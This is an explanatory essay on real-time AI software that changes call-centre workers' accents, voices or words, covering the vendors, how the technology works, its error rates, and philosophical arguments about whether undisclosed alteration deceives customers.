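# Honesty when AI changes a person's voice or words during a live conversation

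## What is being changed when AI alters live speech, and who uses it?

Several companies sell software that changes a person's speech during a live conversation, before the listener hears it. The main buyers are call centres, especially offshore ones, where workers serve customers in another country. Some of this software only removes background noise. Other products change the speaker's pronunciation, replace their voice with a different one, make an angry voice sound calm, or translate what the speaker says and speak the translation in an imitation of their voice.

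In an ordinary call, a customer in Ohio might ring her phone company about a bill and reach a worker in Manila who speaks English with a Filipino accent. A program on the worker's computer changes the pronunciation of the worker's vowels and consonants and sends the altered speech to the customer after a very short delay. She hears an accent close to her own, in a voice that is still more or less the worker's, and usually nobody tells her about the program.

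The worker is human, so a customer who asks "are you a bot?" gets a truthful "no". But AI changes the worker's speech before the customer hears it, and the question is when it is dishonest not to tell her.

### Four degrees of alteration

A *mediating system* is a program that changes what one person hears from another during a live conversation. The alteration is *silent* when nobody has told the listener about it. Whether a silent alteration deceives presumably depends partly on how much it changes, and the products on sale in late 2026 vary widely in how much they change.

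The mildest change is to remove background noise. In *Voice AI in the Contact Center*, Cibelli, marketing manager at the call-centre software company Vonage, explains that its noise cancellation removes background sound from both ends of the call, as well as the voices of people sitting near the worker. The Taipei Times (2025) mentions crowing roosters and ambulance sirens among the sounds that such software removes. Few people would call this deceptive, because the noise isn't part of what the worker is telling the customer, although it might reveal something about where the worker is sitting.

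Even so, this category has no sharp boundary. Sanas, the Californian company that built the market for accent software, also sells "speech enhancement" for poor audio. Speech Technology's *Sanas Launches Real-Time Language Translation and Upgrades Speech Enhancement* explains that this product "reconstructs the foreground", whereas noise cancellation removes the background. A program that reconstructs a voice produces sound that the speaker did not quite make, even if it is meant only to reproduce the voice faithfully.

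*Accent conversion* changes pronunciation in real time while keeping the speaker's own voice. Vendors use names such as softening, neutralisation and harmonisation, and critics call it masking. Sanas prefers "accent translation". Its chief executive, Sharath Keshava Narayana, says in Contact Center Pipeline's *Accommodating the Accents* that the company coined the term to make clear that the change happens in the technology and "not in the person". Narayana adds that the software creates no new words or meanings. If the software works as intended, that is correct, and it is the main argument for treating accent conversion as just a clearer phone line.

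Vendors disagree about what the technology is for. Cibelli writes that Vonage's version may still sound slightly robotic, and that this is intentional because the goal is "not to trick people into thinking they're speaking to someone local". A marketing manager has an interest in describing a flaw as intentional, but the statement does show that the company saw the worry about deception. Krisp, the main rival of Sanas, took the opposite line in April 2026 when it launched a version with British English output. It promises in its announcement that the technology "lets offshore agents sound local to British customers" ("agent" is the industry's word for a call-centre worker). It also presents as a selling point that only 1% of customers mention the modification. Krisp does not explain how it arrived at that figure, and customers may notice something odd without mentioning it.

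*Voice conversion* changes a speaker's voice or the emotion in it. Altered, a company that makes voice-changing software, offers call centres a "Brand Voice", a single voice trained for all of a company's workers, so a customer who rings twice and reaches two different people hears the same voice both times. It also sells speaking styles that make workers "always sound smiling". The EU's European Research Council funded the project behind Alta Voce, a start-up that adjusts how a worker's voice comes across to the customer. *The technology making voice calls more cheerful*, published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, lists conversion rate and sales per hour among the measures the start-up's technology can improve.

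AI can also soften the emotion in a customer's voice before a worker hears it. In February, SoftBank (2026) began selling SoftVoice in Japan, where customers' abuse of service staff has become a recognised social problem. The product analyses the pitch and intensity of an angry customer's voice and gives the worker a calmer version, with the words unchanged. In SoftBank's own tests, this cut an index of perceived anger by more than 30%. The purpose is easy to sympathise with, but when a customer raises her voice to show that she has had enough, the worker hears less of what she means to communicate.

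*Rewriting* changes the words. As of late 2026, the form on general sale is live translation. Google's Pixel phones translate both sides of a phone call, and Google's *Live Translate can Voice Translate calls in with your natural voice* advertises that each party hears the translation in the speaker's natural voice. Android Authority reports that a June 2026 software update brought the feature to the Pixel 10a, and that the phone waits for a pause before it translates. The translation company DeepL launched its own voice-to-voice product in 2026. Translation replaces every word the speaker said, so in literal terms it is the most drastic alteration discussed here. It may also be among the hardest to hide, at least while the listener has to wait through those pauses.

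Correcting or rephrasing speech within one language would be easier to hide, but fewer products do it. *SPARC* (Chung and Chen, 2025) demonstrates a research system, intended for live broadcasting, that detects spoken errors and inserts corrected audio into an ongoing conversation in near real time. No call-centre vendor appears to sell a tool that silently rephrases what a worker has just said. Vendors do sell "agent assist", which *What is real-time agent assist?* (Foster, 2026) describes as software that listens to a call, transcribes it and shows the worker information during the conversation, such as an article, a compliance prompt or a suggested next step. This is not rewriting, even if the worker uses the software's wording, because the worker decides what to say and the customer hears what the worker said.

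That gap in the market may not last. Translation systems already replace a speaker's words while keeping their voice, and making blunt English polite is not obviously harder than translating it into French.

Vendors also tend to sell different degrees of alteration together. Vonage offers noise cancellation, accent conversion and (through Krisp) translation in one suite, and a licence for accent conversion includes noise cancellation. Altered combines noise reduction, accent changes and its brand voice. So a company that says it uses AI to improve call quality could mean anything from reducing background noise to making the speaker sound like a different person.

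### The people and companies on the call

Four parties matter throughout: the worker who speaks, the listener who hears the altered speech, the vendor that makes the software and the deployer that uses it on its calls. The listener is usually the customer, but with SoftVoice it is the worker. The worker is also the listener with a product that Krisp launched in March 2026, which changes the *customer's* accent so that the worker can follow it. Fisher explains in *Krisp Launches Customer Accent Conversion for Global Contact Centers* (2026) that only the audio on the worker's side changes, and the customer notices nothing. In the Ohio call the speaker knows about the alteration and the listener does not, whereas here the worker can know that the accent is artificial and the customer may not. Any complaint about this would be less about deceiving a listener than about altering someone's voice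 without asking.

"Deployer" can also cover two companies at once. Many brands outsource their customer service to a company that employs the workers and runs the software, while customers believe they are talking to the brand. The largest outsourcer, the French company Teleperformance, also owns a stake in the vendor and resells its product. It would not tell reporters which of its clients use accent conversion, so a customer had no obvious way to find out whether her bank was one of them.

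A *voice bot*, by contrast, is an AI system that holds the conversation itself, with no human speaking, so the honest answer to "are you a bot?" is yes. But products that mix AI and human speakers are arriving. *Sanas Supervised AI for contact centers* (Foroudian, 2026) describes a system in which one person oversees up to four AI-led calls and can take over any of them midway, then hand it back. On such a call, the true answer to "are you a bot?" depends on when the customer asks. An executive at UnitedHealthcare, the American health insurer, praises the system on Sanas's website, recalling a case in which the human supervisor "stepped in mid-sentence".

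### How accent conversion spread

Sanas says in *Everyone Deserves to be Understood* that Shawn Zhang, Max Serebryakov and Andrés Pérez Soderi founded the company at Stanford University in 2020, after a classmate told them about losing a call-centre job because of his accent. It also says it raised $5 million in 2021, $32 million in 2022 and $65 million in 2025. The journalists who first covered the company were mostly uneasy. Popular Science's *A startup is using AI to make call center workers sound ‘American’* noted that workers were already adopting American nicknames and taking accent lessons, and reported critics' fear that the software would leave customers' prejudice unaddressed and place the burden on the people who suffer from it.

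Most people who have heard of the technology probably heard of it in early 2025, through Teleperformance. The company, which had used Sanas's software since 2023, announced that it had bought a stake of about $13 million in Sanas and would become its exclusive reseller. In its statement, Teleperformance described "softening" its workers' accents "to more closely align with clear spoken English", which seems to imply that Indian and Filipino English is not already clear. The Taipei Times reported that the company was rolling the system out in its Indian call centres. Thomas Mackenbrock, the deputy chief executive, said the system could "neutralize the accent of the Indian speaker with zero latency" and that it "creates more intimacy", shortens calls and satisfies customers.

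Teleperformance had about 490,000 employees at the end of 2023, more than 90,000 of them in India, according to International Business Times UK's *Teleperformance uses AI to 'Neutralise' Indian Accents to Help Reduce Miscommunication*. Its British clients include the National Health Service, Vodafone and eBay, though nothing public shows that any of the three uses the software. Sanas has disclosed more than Teleperformance about which clients do. Its case study on Teleperformance reports that Samsung asked for more licences, and that Cricket Wireless, an American mobile operator that had been hesitant about moving calls offshore, reconsidered after seeing the results.

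Mitchell (2025) writes in *Krisp Asks Court to Toss Sanas Claims, Launches Countersuit* that Sanas had no competitor until Krisp released a rival product in April 2025. Krisp soon won over Everise, an outsourcer with more than 28,000 workers that had been one of Sanas's biggest customers. Smaller rivals include Tomato.ai, whose founder says in VentureBeat's *Tomato.ai launches zero-shot accent softening model to revolutionize call center industry* that it aims to make speech easier to follow and "to improve trust", which has little to do with intelligibility. Sanas sued Krisp in July 2025 over patents and trade secrets, and Krisp countersued. In September 2026 the US patent office agreed to review six of Sanas's patents, with decisions due in about a year, so it is not yet settled who may sell this technology in the United States.

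Nobody has published a good count of the workers who speak through accent conversion. Mitchell reports that 12 of the 20 largest outsourcers had deployed it as of 2024, so it is common in the industry, but that figure doesn't measure how many calls use it. Sanas gives 5,000 call-centre workers for 2023 and more than 30,000 for 2024. It then gives 750,000 "users" for 2025, and Sanas (2026) reports over a million daily users and $77 million in annual recurring revenue. These later figures cover all its products, including a free noise-cancellation tool, so they are not counts of people using accent conversion. The revenue works out at about $77 per user per year, so many of the million daily users probably pay little or nothing.

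Amit Kale, a Teleperformance employee quoted on Sanas's website, says that about 11,000 of the company's workers in the Philippines use accent conversion and roughly 9,000 more use noise cancellation. He adds that the workers "no longer get asked where they're based". Combined with the 2024 count, the later Indian rollout and Krisp's customers, the worldwide total must be at least in the tens of thousands and could well be in the hundreds of thousands.

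In August 2026, Sanas thanked 200 enterprise customers, including UnitedHealth Group, Comcast, American Express and Wells Fargo, but did not specify which of its products each one uses (Sanas, 2026). Some customers report results beyond comfort. The head of collections at Robinhood, the American brokerage, says on Sanas's website that the share of outbound calls in which the right person came to the phone and verified their identity rose from 11% to 26% with the software. Sanas chose which customers to quote, however. *A new voice morphing application*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reports that a search in March 2025 found no credible outside evaluation of Sanas.

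The software is also starting to become available outside call centres. In June 2026 Sanas opened its products to individuals and small businesses, and offered developers a kit for building them into other applications (*We're at CCW this week. Come say hello and see what’s new*, 2026). Two months later Mavenir (2026), which makes software for mobile phone networks, announced a plan to build Sanas's accent conversion and translation into the networks. The two companies must still validate the technology together before operators can buy it. If they succeed, the phone company could be the deployer on an ordinary private call.

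## How does the software change speech, and what can go wrong?

A customer who talks to a worker through accent conversion hears newly generated sound. The program analyses the worker's speech and, a fraction of a second later, synthesises a version with a different pronunciation. Sanas's patent application, *Real-Time Accent Conversion Model* (2022), describes the output as a "synthesized version" of the speech. The company's chief executive made the technology sound more like a filter when he told Contact Center Pipeline that it "enhances the natural speech that's already there". Synthesis can reproduce the worker's words faithfully, but it can also produce a clear, natural-sounding word that the worker never said.

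### How accent conversion works

In the design Sanas describes in the application, the program sits between the worker's microphone and the calling software. It cuts the incoming sound into short frames and classifies each one by its *phoneme*, the smallest unit of sound that can distinguish one word from another, such as the "p" in "pat" and the "b" in "bat". This produces a sequence of numbers that represents sounds and contains no written words. A second model, trained on recordings in both accents, maps these sounds to the target pronunciation. It outputs a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time, which a vocoder then converts into audio.

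To keep the worker's own voice, the program must also separate the phonemes from pitch and from *timbre*, the quality that makes two people singing the same note sound different. *PHONOS* (Quamer, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) describes a converter from Indian to American English that separates phonemes from timbre. An encoder reduces each 20 milliseconds of speech to one of 200 codes, which stand for sounds and are meant to contain no information about the speaker. A separate set of numbers, the speaker embedding, summarises the worker's voice. The converter replaces the Indian English codes with American ones, and a decoder generates speech from the new codes and the speaker embedding.

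Training an accent converter ideally requires recordings of the same person saying the same sentence in both accents, which few people can supply. Quamer and colleagues instead generated an American-accented reading of each sentence, aligned it with the Indian speaker's timing and resynthesised it in that speaker's voice. They then trained their converter to imitate the result. The converter keeps the speaker's original timing, so any part of the accent that lies in the rhythm remains.

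Some accent converters do not keep the speaker's voice. In a 2022 application, Sanas described a version whose output "will tend to sound like the target speaker", a single American whose recordings trained the model. According to the application, this can simplify the processing and reduce delay. It would count as voice conversion, even though Sanas called it accent conversion. The company's product page, *Accent Translation*, now advertises that the software keeps the speaker's "natural voice, tone, and emotion intact".

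Press accounts sometimes get the mechanism wrong. TechSpot reported that Sanas's system transcribes the worker's words and then uses text-to-speech, but the patent's claims specify a "non-text" representation. In Earley Information Science's *Breaking Accent Barriers in the Enterprise* (2023), Sanas's co-founder Maxim Serebryakov explains that the company tried going through text, which he calls "a very lossy form of data", but this added too much delay and lost the melody of speech.

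### What fits into 200 milliseconds

Shawn Zhang, Sanas's chief technology officer, says in HR Reporter's *'The goal is not to erase accents'* that accent conversion takes 200 milliseconds in almost all deployments. The software runs on the worker's laptop, which avoids a round trip to a distant server. SiliconANGLE (2025) gives the same figure for Krisp. Freethink's *Startup breaks through “accent barrier” with real-time translator* reports that another Sanas co-founder considers a delay under 300 milliseconds generally imperceptible, and that a Zoom call alone accounts for about 50 of those milliseconds.

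Sanas has not published a breakdown of its 200-millisecond delay, but Quamer and colleagues give one for PHONOS. The program must first collect a chunk of speech. It then waits for a little of the speech that follows, known as *look-ahead*, because how a sound should be pronounced depends partly on the sounds after it. The rest of the delay is computation.

| Part of the delay (milliseconds) | With a graphics processor | With an ordinary processor |
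|---|---|---|
| Collecting a chunk of speech | 80 | 160 |
| Look-ahead | 120 | 120 |
| Computation | 41 | 90 |
| Total | 241 | 370 |

Both totals exceed 200 milliseconds. Suppose that a commercial program also collects 80 milliseconds of speech at a time and needs 40 for computation. To stay within 200, it could use only 80 for look-ahead. Picovoice, a speech-recognition company, estimates that people take 400 to 500 milliseconds to say a word, so the program would have to generate each sound after hearing at most a fifth of a word beyond it.

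The software's short look-ahead limits what it can correct. *The AI startup erasing call center worker accents* (Chan, 2022) describes a demonstration in which the software stressed the wrong syllable of "technology". Chan doesn't say why, but short look-ahead could cause such a mistake. "Technical" has its stress on the first syllable and "technology" on the second. If a worker stresses the first syllable of "technology", the software has to weaken that syllable before it has received enough of the word to tell it from "technical".

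Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming Non-Autoregressive Model for Accent Conversion and Pronunciation Improvement*, provide the best evidence that look-ahead matters. They measured errors by *word error rate*. Researchers run the speech through an automatic transcriber, compare the transcript with what the speaker actually said, and calculate

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words and N the number of words the speaker said.

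Their converter has a delay of 800 milliseconds, 640 of which are look-ahead. On accented sentences chosen for being hard to transcribe, it reduced the word error rate from 18.3% to 14.1%. They also trained a variant without look-ahead in the stages that correct the pronunciation and generate the audio. Its error rate was 33.5%, considerably worse than that of the original speech. It also barely changed the accent. Ten listeners rated how native the speech sounded on a five-point scale, and gave the full version 3.78, the variant 1.23 and the original speech 1.12.

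An 800-millisecond delay is awkward on a phone call because people start to talk over each other. Vendors have chosen a much shorter delay, which presumably makes the software somewhat less accurate.

### How many words go wrong?

Of the published systems, PHONOS has the delay closest to that of the commercial ones. Quamer and colleagues tested it on 400 recorded sentences from four Indian speakers. The transcriber got 11% of words wrong in the original recordings and 24% after conversion. It got 5% wrong with American speakers. The researchers suspect that the encoder, which was trained mainly on native speakers, misclassifies Indian sounds. When they passed the Indian speech through the same encoder and decoder without changing the accent, the error rate was even higher, at 35%, so the accent change itself doesn't seem to cause the extra errors.

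If a worker speaks for half of a five-minute call at 120 words a minute, they say 300 words. If the error rate for recorded sentences also holds for conversation, a rate of 24% means that the transcriber gets about 72 of those words wrong, compared with 33 without the software. That is roughly one additional error for every four seconds of the worker's speech. With the slower converter that Nguyen and colleagues built, the transcriber would make 42 errors instead of 55, so the software would help.

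A customer would not mishear 72 words, because people use context far better than the small transcriber in this test, and many of the errors would be trivial. The comparison between 72 and 33 is more informative than either number, but it may not apply to human listeners, since the software might make speech easier for an American to follow but harder for a machine. Sanas and Krisp may also do much better than a university laboratory, but Language Log's search for outside evaluations of Sanas found nothing credible, so it is hard to know.

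Errors remain even when the software can process a complete recording instead of live speech. *AccentCanvas* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared converters that work this way. Four that used only the sound had word error rates between 11% and 29%. A fifth, which also received a written transcript, had a rate of 3%, but listeners rated its naturalness at 1.58 out of 5.

The errors may also affect some accents more than others. The converter in *Accent Normalization Using Self-Supervised Discrete Tokens with Non-Parallel Data* (2025) reduced Hindi accents less well than the others, probably because its inventory of sounds did not capture consonants that Hindi speakers make with the tongue curled back. This matters because India is one of the industry's main markets. In the Sanas patent application *System and Method for Automatic Alignment of Phonetic Content* (2026), Pfeifenberger and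 Zhang write that existing converters "may produce inaccurate or inconsistent results" for accents far from their training data. Patent applicants have a reason to criticize existing methods, and the passage doesn't cover how well Sanas's current product performs.

Researchers also measure how much of the speaker's voice the software preserves. A speaker-recognition program summarises the voice before and after conversion, and a score of 1 means the summaries match exactly. Nguyen and colleagues' system scored 0.85, which is about their threshold for considering two recordings likely to come from the same person. PHONOS scored 0.72, compared with 0.86 when it left the accent unchanged. The two teams used different recognition programs, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the drop within PHONOS suggests that accent is part of what makes a voice recognisable. Quamer and colleagues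 welcome the drop because they are developing the technology to hide speakers' identities, but it is a defect for a vendor that promises to keep the worker's voice.

### Why rewriting is slower and riskier

To change a person's words, software first has to transcribe them with a speech recogniser. A language model then changes the text, and a synthesiser speaks the new version, often in a copy of the person's voice. Two research systems already do this within one language. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) transcribes the speech of people who stutter, repairs the text with OpenAI's GPT-4o and generates fluent speech in the speaker's cloned voice. *AI Twin* (2026) rephrases the sentences of people learning English and speaks them in the learner's own voice with a near-standard accent.

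Voice bots use the same three components, and *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) gives a typical delay budget of 400 milliseconds for recognition, 800 for the language model and 400 for synthesis, or 1.6 seconds in all. Running the stages in parallel reduces the wait to about 900 milliseconds, still more than four times Sanas's figure. Mistakes also pass from one component to the next, as *NaturalFlow* (2026) points out about translation systems, so a word that the recogniser gets wrong reaches the language model as if the speaker had said it.

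Faster computers would shorten these stages, but a rewriter also has to wait for the speaker. A German speaker who says "I cannot pay the bill today" may put the "not" near the end of the sentence, and an interpreter who starts too early will have said that the speaker can pay. *DIAL-S2ST* (Choi, Ahn and Chung, 2026) measured how delay affects the quality of live translation from French to English. With an average delay of 1.8 seconds, the system scored 32.5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference. At 2.8 seconds it scored 35.6. Its score for preserving the speaker's voice was about 0.39.

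Other systems take longer. In *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation*, Xue, Ouyang and Li (2026) tested three systems on translating short German speeches into English and found average delays of 3.3 to 5.9 seconds. The slowest system translated best. On ten-minute talks, the delay grew as the speaker went on. One commercial system finished some Japanese translations more than 200 seconds behind, because its Japanese sentences took longer to say than the English originals. It would fall less far behind in a phone conversation, where people stop to let each other speak.

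Software that translates aloud cannot take back a word the listener has heard, whereas software that writes captions can go back and correct a mistake. *Babelfish* (2026) notes that early output "risks irreversible errors", while waiting adds delay. Speech recognition has the same problem on a smaller scale. In the *VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming Technical Report* (2026), each additional 0.27 seconds of look-ahead lowered the error rate by about 1.25 percentage points. *Selective Lookahead for Attention-Based Streaming ASR* (2026) presents a method that waits only when the sound is unclear, which cut the typical delay from 860 to 306 milliseconds without adding errors. But the method cannot catch words that sound the same, or small words that the recogniser has swapped with apparent confidence, because nothing in the sound marks them as doubtful.

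The language model can then add errors. Text-only correctors, which receive the transcript but not the audio, are commonly used to clean up speech recognition. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) reports that they introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the transcripts that had been correct. The overall word error rate didn't reveal this damage because it combines new errors with repairs. Giving the audio to a model that had been correcting too much reduced the damage.

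Some of these errors reverse the meaning. *AI_LectureNote* (2026) tested software that tidied up transcripts of medical lectures in Korean and English. In one lecture, advice on preventing hypokalemia (too little potassium in the blood) became advice on preventing hyperkalemia (too much). In another, the software added ibuprofen, which the lecturer had not mentioned. It also corrected some serious transcript errors, such as "Annihilation" where the lecturer had said "Inhalation" in a talk about anthrax.

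### What can go wrong on a call

The simplest failure is a wrong word or digit. Serebryakov mentions that Japanese speakers of English sometimes exchange "l" and "r". Suppose a worker with this accent says "we will correct the payment" with a consonant halfway between the two. American English requires one or the other, so the converter has to choose, and the customer may hear "we will collect the payment", which also makes sense. "Fifteen" and "fifty" can be confused in the same way, and a wrong number in a price or a date is hard to spot because other numbers would also make sense there.

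A second failure is losing emotion or hesitation. If a worker says "it should, um, arrive on Friday", the customer can hear from the pause that she shouldn't plan her day around it. Rewriting software that changes this to "it should arrive on Friday" removes that doubt. STEAMROLLER removes stuttered repetitions and blocks because its users want it to, but a system that did the same for everyone would need to distinguish stuttering from uncertainty. Accent converters are safer here, since they can carry over pauses and pitch without converting the speech to text. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that preserving a speaker's melody sometimes also preserved the accent, so a vendor who wants to remove more of the accent has a reason to change the melody too. Neither they nor Quamer and colleagues measured whether emotion survived.

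The most serious failure is changing what a speaker commits to. Suppose a worker says "I'll try to refund you today", and software told to make the worker sound confident changes it to "I will refund you today". The customer now has a promise that the worker did not make, regardless of who is legally responsible for it. Word error rate is a poor measure of this kind of mistake because it counts the loss of "try" the same as the loss of "the".

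Accent conversion could also change a commitment, but only by accident. Many Indian speakers pronounce "can't" with a long "ah", which makes it easy to tell from "can". In American English the two words have nearly the same vowel, and speakers often don't pronounce the final "t" clearly. A converter that produced a perfect American accent would therefore remove one of the cues that distinguish "I can't waive the fee" from "I can waive the fee".

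People on a phone call normally clear up misunderstandings by asking, as when a customer hears a garbled word and says "sorry?". She has no reason to ask if the software produces a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. The worker is unlikely to notice the error either, if they hear only their own voice and not the version the customer receives. Errors may therefore last longer when the synthesized speech sounds better.

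### What each design has to understand

A pronunciation converter can work without processing the meaning of speech. PHONOS replaces codes for sounds with other codes, and nothing in it represents concepts such as a refund or a promise. It would process a lie the same way as the truth. Its developers could not program it to handle prices more carefully, or to stop when a customer asks where the worker is, because it cannot recognise either.

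A rewriter needs the speaker's words, and it cannot rephrase them reliably without some model of what they mean. This makes it more dangerous, because it can produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning. It also gives developers more control, since they could set it to leave numbers, negations and promises unchanged. They could also have it show the worker a proposed change before the customer hears it, although this would add yet more delay.

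The difference may shrink as converters improve. Choosing between "correct" and "collect" requires knowing which word is more likely, so a converter that fixed such errors would need some model of language, though perhaps not of meaning. A call centre can also run accent conversion alongside agent-assist software, which already gives it a live transcript of the call, and could check that transcript for things the converter cannot detect. Zhang says that audio never passes through Sanas's servers, so Sanas itself would not normally know what a worker had said.

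## Is it deception if every word the customer hears is true?

It can be, because people can deceive without saying anything false. A worker in Manila who sounds American and says only true things has not lied, since lying requires a false statement and an accent isn't a statement. But a company that gives its workers American accents so that customers will think the workers are in America is deceiving those customers. Most real cases are less clear, because the same software can also make a worker easier to understand, and a company may want both the clarity and the false impression.

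### Lying, deceiving, misleading and withholding

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition of lying: you lie if you make a statement you believe to be false, intending the person you are addressing to believe it. Someone who wears a wig or fakes a limp isn't lying, because they aren't making a statement. By the same reasoning, using a synthetic accent isn't lying.

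Under the traditional definition in the same entry, to *deceive* someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. Deception doesn't require a statement. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, uses Kant's example of putting luggage outside your front door so that your neighbours will think you are leaving town. The encyclopedia's examples of deception include "making a truthful statement, but faking an accent", which comes close to describing the call from Ohio. But such a call might not meet the definition, which requires that somebody intend the customer to have the false belief and that she actually form it.

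*Misleading* is a broader term, since many philosophers use it for causing false beliefs either intentionally or by accident. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (2021), the philosopher Jennifer Saul says a person misleads negligently if they make a claim that is likely to mislead and don't take enough care to prevent this. Her example is a public health official who truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 rates are falling, without considering that listeners may not know about a shortage of tests. Saul is writing about claims, but the idea extends naturally to accents. A company that installs the software to make speech clearer, without considering what customers will conclude from the new accent, is in much the same position as the official.

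*Withholding* means not providing information. It usually leaves a person ignorant rather than mistaken. A customer who has no idea where the worker is has no false belief about it, unlike one who wrongly thinks the worker is in Ohio. The philosopher Thomas Carson argues that withholding can still amount to deception when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to provide the information. His example is a tax adviser who doesn't mention an exemption, so that the client wrongly believes she can't save any more tax. James Mahon doubts this in *Lying and Deception* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), because an adviser can fail in a duty to speak without intending the client to believe anything false. If Mahon is right, a company's silence about its software does not by itself show deception. But the company also produces the sound that gives customers the wrong idea.

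Saul argues in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) that deliberately misleading someone is no better than lying to them, all else being equal. As Barber presents Saul's reasoning, a moral difference would have to come from the outcome, the motive or the method, but the outcome and motive are the same and the difference in method is morally irrelevant. Barber objects that methods sometimes do matter, since asking for your bicycle is better than taking it in the night, but agrees that a deceiver deserves little credit for avoiding literally false words. *Better Lie* argues that misleading is generally worse than lying, because it exploits the listener's willingness to work out what the speaker means.

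Other philosophers, including Seana Shiffrin, think that lying is wrong in a special way because it corrupts linguistic communication. If they are right, a lie is worse than a misleading accent, but that doesn't make the accent acceptable.

### Who is speaking?

Some people may feel that the customer isn't hearing the worker at all. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) offers a way to make this worry precise by dividing the speaker into three roles. The *animator* produces the sound. The *author* chooses the words and the sentiments they express. The *principal* is the party whose position the words express and who is committed to them. One person usually fills all three roles, but *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) gives the example of a press secretary who reads a speechwriter's words on behalf of a head of state.

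Call centres split these roles even without AI. When a worker reads "we value your loyalty" from a script, the worker is the animator, somebody in marketing is the author, and the company is the principal. This deceives hardly any customers, because they know that call centres use scripts.

Noise removal doesn't change the roles. With accent conversion, the worker shares the animator's role with a program. Goffman allows for speakers who share it with a telephone or a loudspeaker, but a telephone transmits the worker's pronunciation, while the converter replaces it. The worker is still the author, except when the program makes a mistake. If it turns "correct the payment" into "collect the payment", nobody chose the word "collect", but the customer will reasonably take it as the company's position.

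Goffman's author selects sentiments as well as words, so voice conversion can affect authorship even when it changes no words. If software makes a bored worker sound as if they are smiling, the worker has chosen the words but the company has chosen the sentiment. Rewriting goes further because the software helps choose the words too. When it changes "I'll try to refund you" to "I will refund you", it commits the principal to something that no person decided to say. Live translation replaces every word, but it is easier to defend because it is done openly. Goffman lists simultaneous translation among the ways in which people openly speak for someone else in someone else's words.

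That openness matters more than how many roles the software takes over. Goffman points out that the word "speaker" often implies that one person fills all three roles, so a customer who doesn't know about the software will probably assume the smile or the promise came from the worker.

Accent conversion fits this analysis less well. The worker normally remains the author and the company the principal, so the customer is not wrong about who chose the words or who stands behind them. Any false belief she forms is more likely to be about where the worker is or where they come from.

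### The case that silent accent conversion is innocent

Vendors' simplest defence is that the software doesn't change the speaker's words. Fisher (2025) repeats this defence in *Can You Understand Me Now?*, an article sponsored by Sanas. When the software works properly, this fully rebuts a charge of lying, but not a charge of deception. A person can deceive without saying anything, as in Kant's example of someone who packs luggage so that others will think he is leaving on a journey.

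Shawn Zhang, Sanas's chief technology officer, has a better argument. He told HR Reporter that accent conversion is like noise cancellation, which people use for clarity and not to hide that they are somewhere noisy. If a company also uses accent conversion for clarity, it seems unfair to call it a deception when noise cancellation is considered a convenience.

But Frank on Fraud's *AI Masking Tool Could Hide Impersonation Scams* points out that background sounds have helped people realise that callers weren't where they claimed to be. If a company removed the sound of roosters so that customers would think they were calling an office in Chicago, it would be using noise cancellation to deceive them. Zhang's comparison therefore works only for companies that really want clarity.

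Removing a rooster's crow from a call leaves the customer with less evidence about where the worker is, whereas adding an American accent gives her new evidence that points to the wrong country. Noise cancellation is therefore closer to withholding information, and accent conversion is closer to Kant's luggage. This objection to accent conversion is weaker when the new accent doesn't suggest a particular place, as with Vonage's software, whose output Cibelli describes as "mid-Atlantic-sounding".

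Defenders can also point out that people have always had a telephone voice. Contact Center Pipeline (2026) mentions employees of international banks in India who switch to a neutral accent for customers and return to their natural speech with colleagues. Few people would accuse them of deception. However, most listeners know that people speak differently on the phone, and presumably far fewer know that software can replace an accent during a call. A telephone voice can also deceive without AI, as when an employer trains a worker to sound Texan and tells them to introduce themselves as "Jenny from Dallas." The comparison is therefore good evidence that AI isn't what makes an artificial accent deceptive, but it doesn't show that every artificial accent is honest.

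The most serious argument for changing a worker's accent is that customers have no right to hear an accent they would use to discriminate. If a customer is ruder to Filipinos than to Americans, why should a Filipino worker have to reveal their nationality? In UC Today's *You Can Change Your Agent's Accents Using AI, but Should You?*, supporters of the technology argue that the real discrimination is letting accent bias keep affecting workers' careers.

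Philosophers have made a similar argument about racial *passing*, in which someone lets others take them for a member of a different race. *Non-Ideal Theory and Racial Passing* argues that passing under oppression is not a moral deficiency, because nobody would need to pass in an ideal world. *The Burdened Virtue of Racial Passing* (Krishnamurthy, 2022) treats passing as a way to escape and undermine racial injustice, though one with its own drawbacks.

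This seems right as a defence of a worker who chooses to hide their accent, but it is a weaker defence of the company. A person who passes chooses to do so and escapes the injustice, whereas a call centre employer may turn the software on for everyone and keep the additional revenue. Even passing may not always be innocent. Harrelson (2022) argues in *Racial Fraud and the American Binary* that deceptions about ancestry can sometimes be fraud. In *Accentism for profit?*, the linguists Babel and Cardoso doubt that hiding the accent is a remedy at all. They compare accent software to glasses that change the skin tone of everyone the wearer sees, and argue that people have to see race in order to see racism.

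The argument also assumes that customers use accents only to discriminate. A customer may also use an accent to guess something she has a legitimate interest in knowing, such as which country's laws apply to the person reading her bank records. The company could tell her the country and still change the accent. But this would not fully protect the worker, because a prejudiced customer can be just as rude to someone she knows is in Manila. The customer's interest in knowing therefore conflicts with the worker's interest in not being abused, and a definition of deception cannot settle which should take priority.

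### The case that it deceives

Critics of undisclosed accent conversion focus on what customers end up believing. Christy Zhou Koval, who studies accent discrimination at Queen's University in Canada, sees possible benefits for workers but told HR Reporter that a company that doesn't tell customers about the software is "basically deceiving" them. The Canadian union Unifor made a similar complaint to a parliamentary committee in April, according to Global News. Its telecommunications director, Roch LeBlanc, said the software alters "how customers perceive who they're talking to".

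When a customer calls about a billing problem and hears a familiar accent, she assumes, probably without thinking about it, that the worker is in her own country. The accent doesn't prove this, since plenty of Americans live abroad and some people in Manila grew up in California, but she isn't weighing evidence about the worker's location. People in the industry know customers make this assumption. Krisp advertises a local sound, and Cibelli worries about accusations of trickery.

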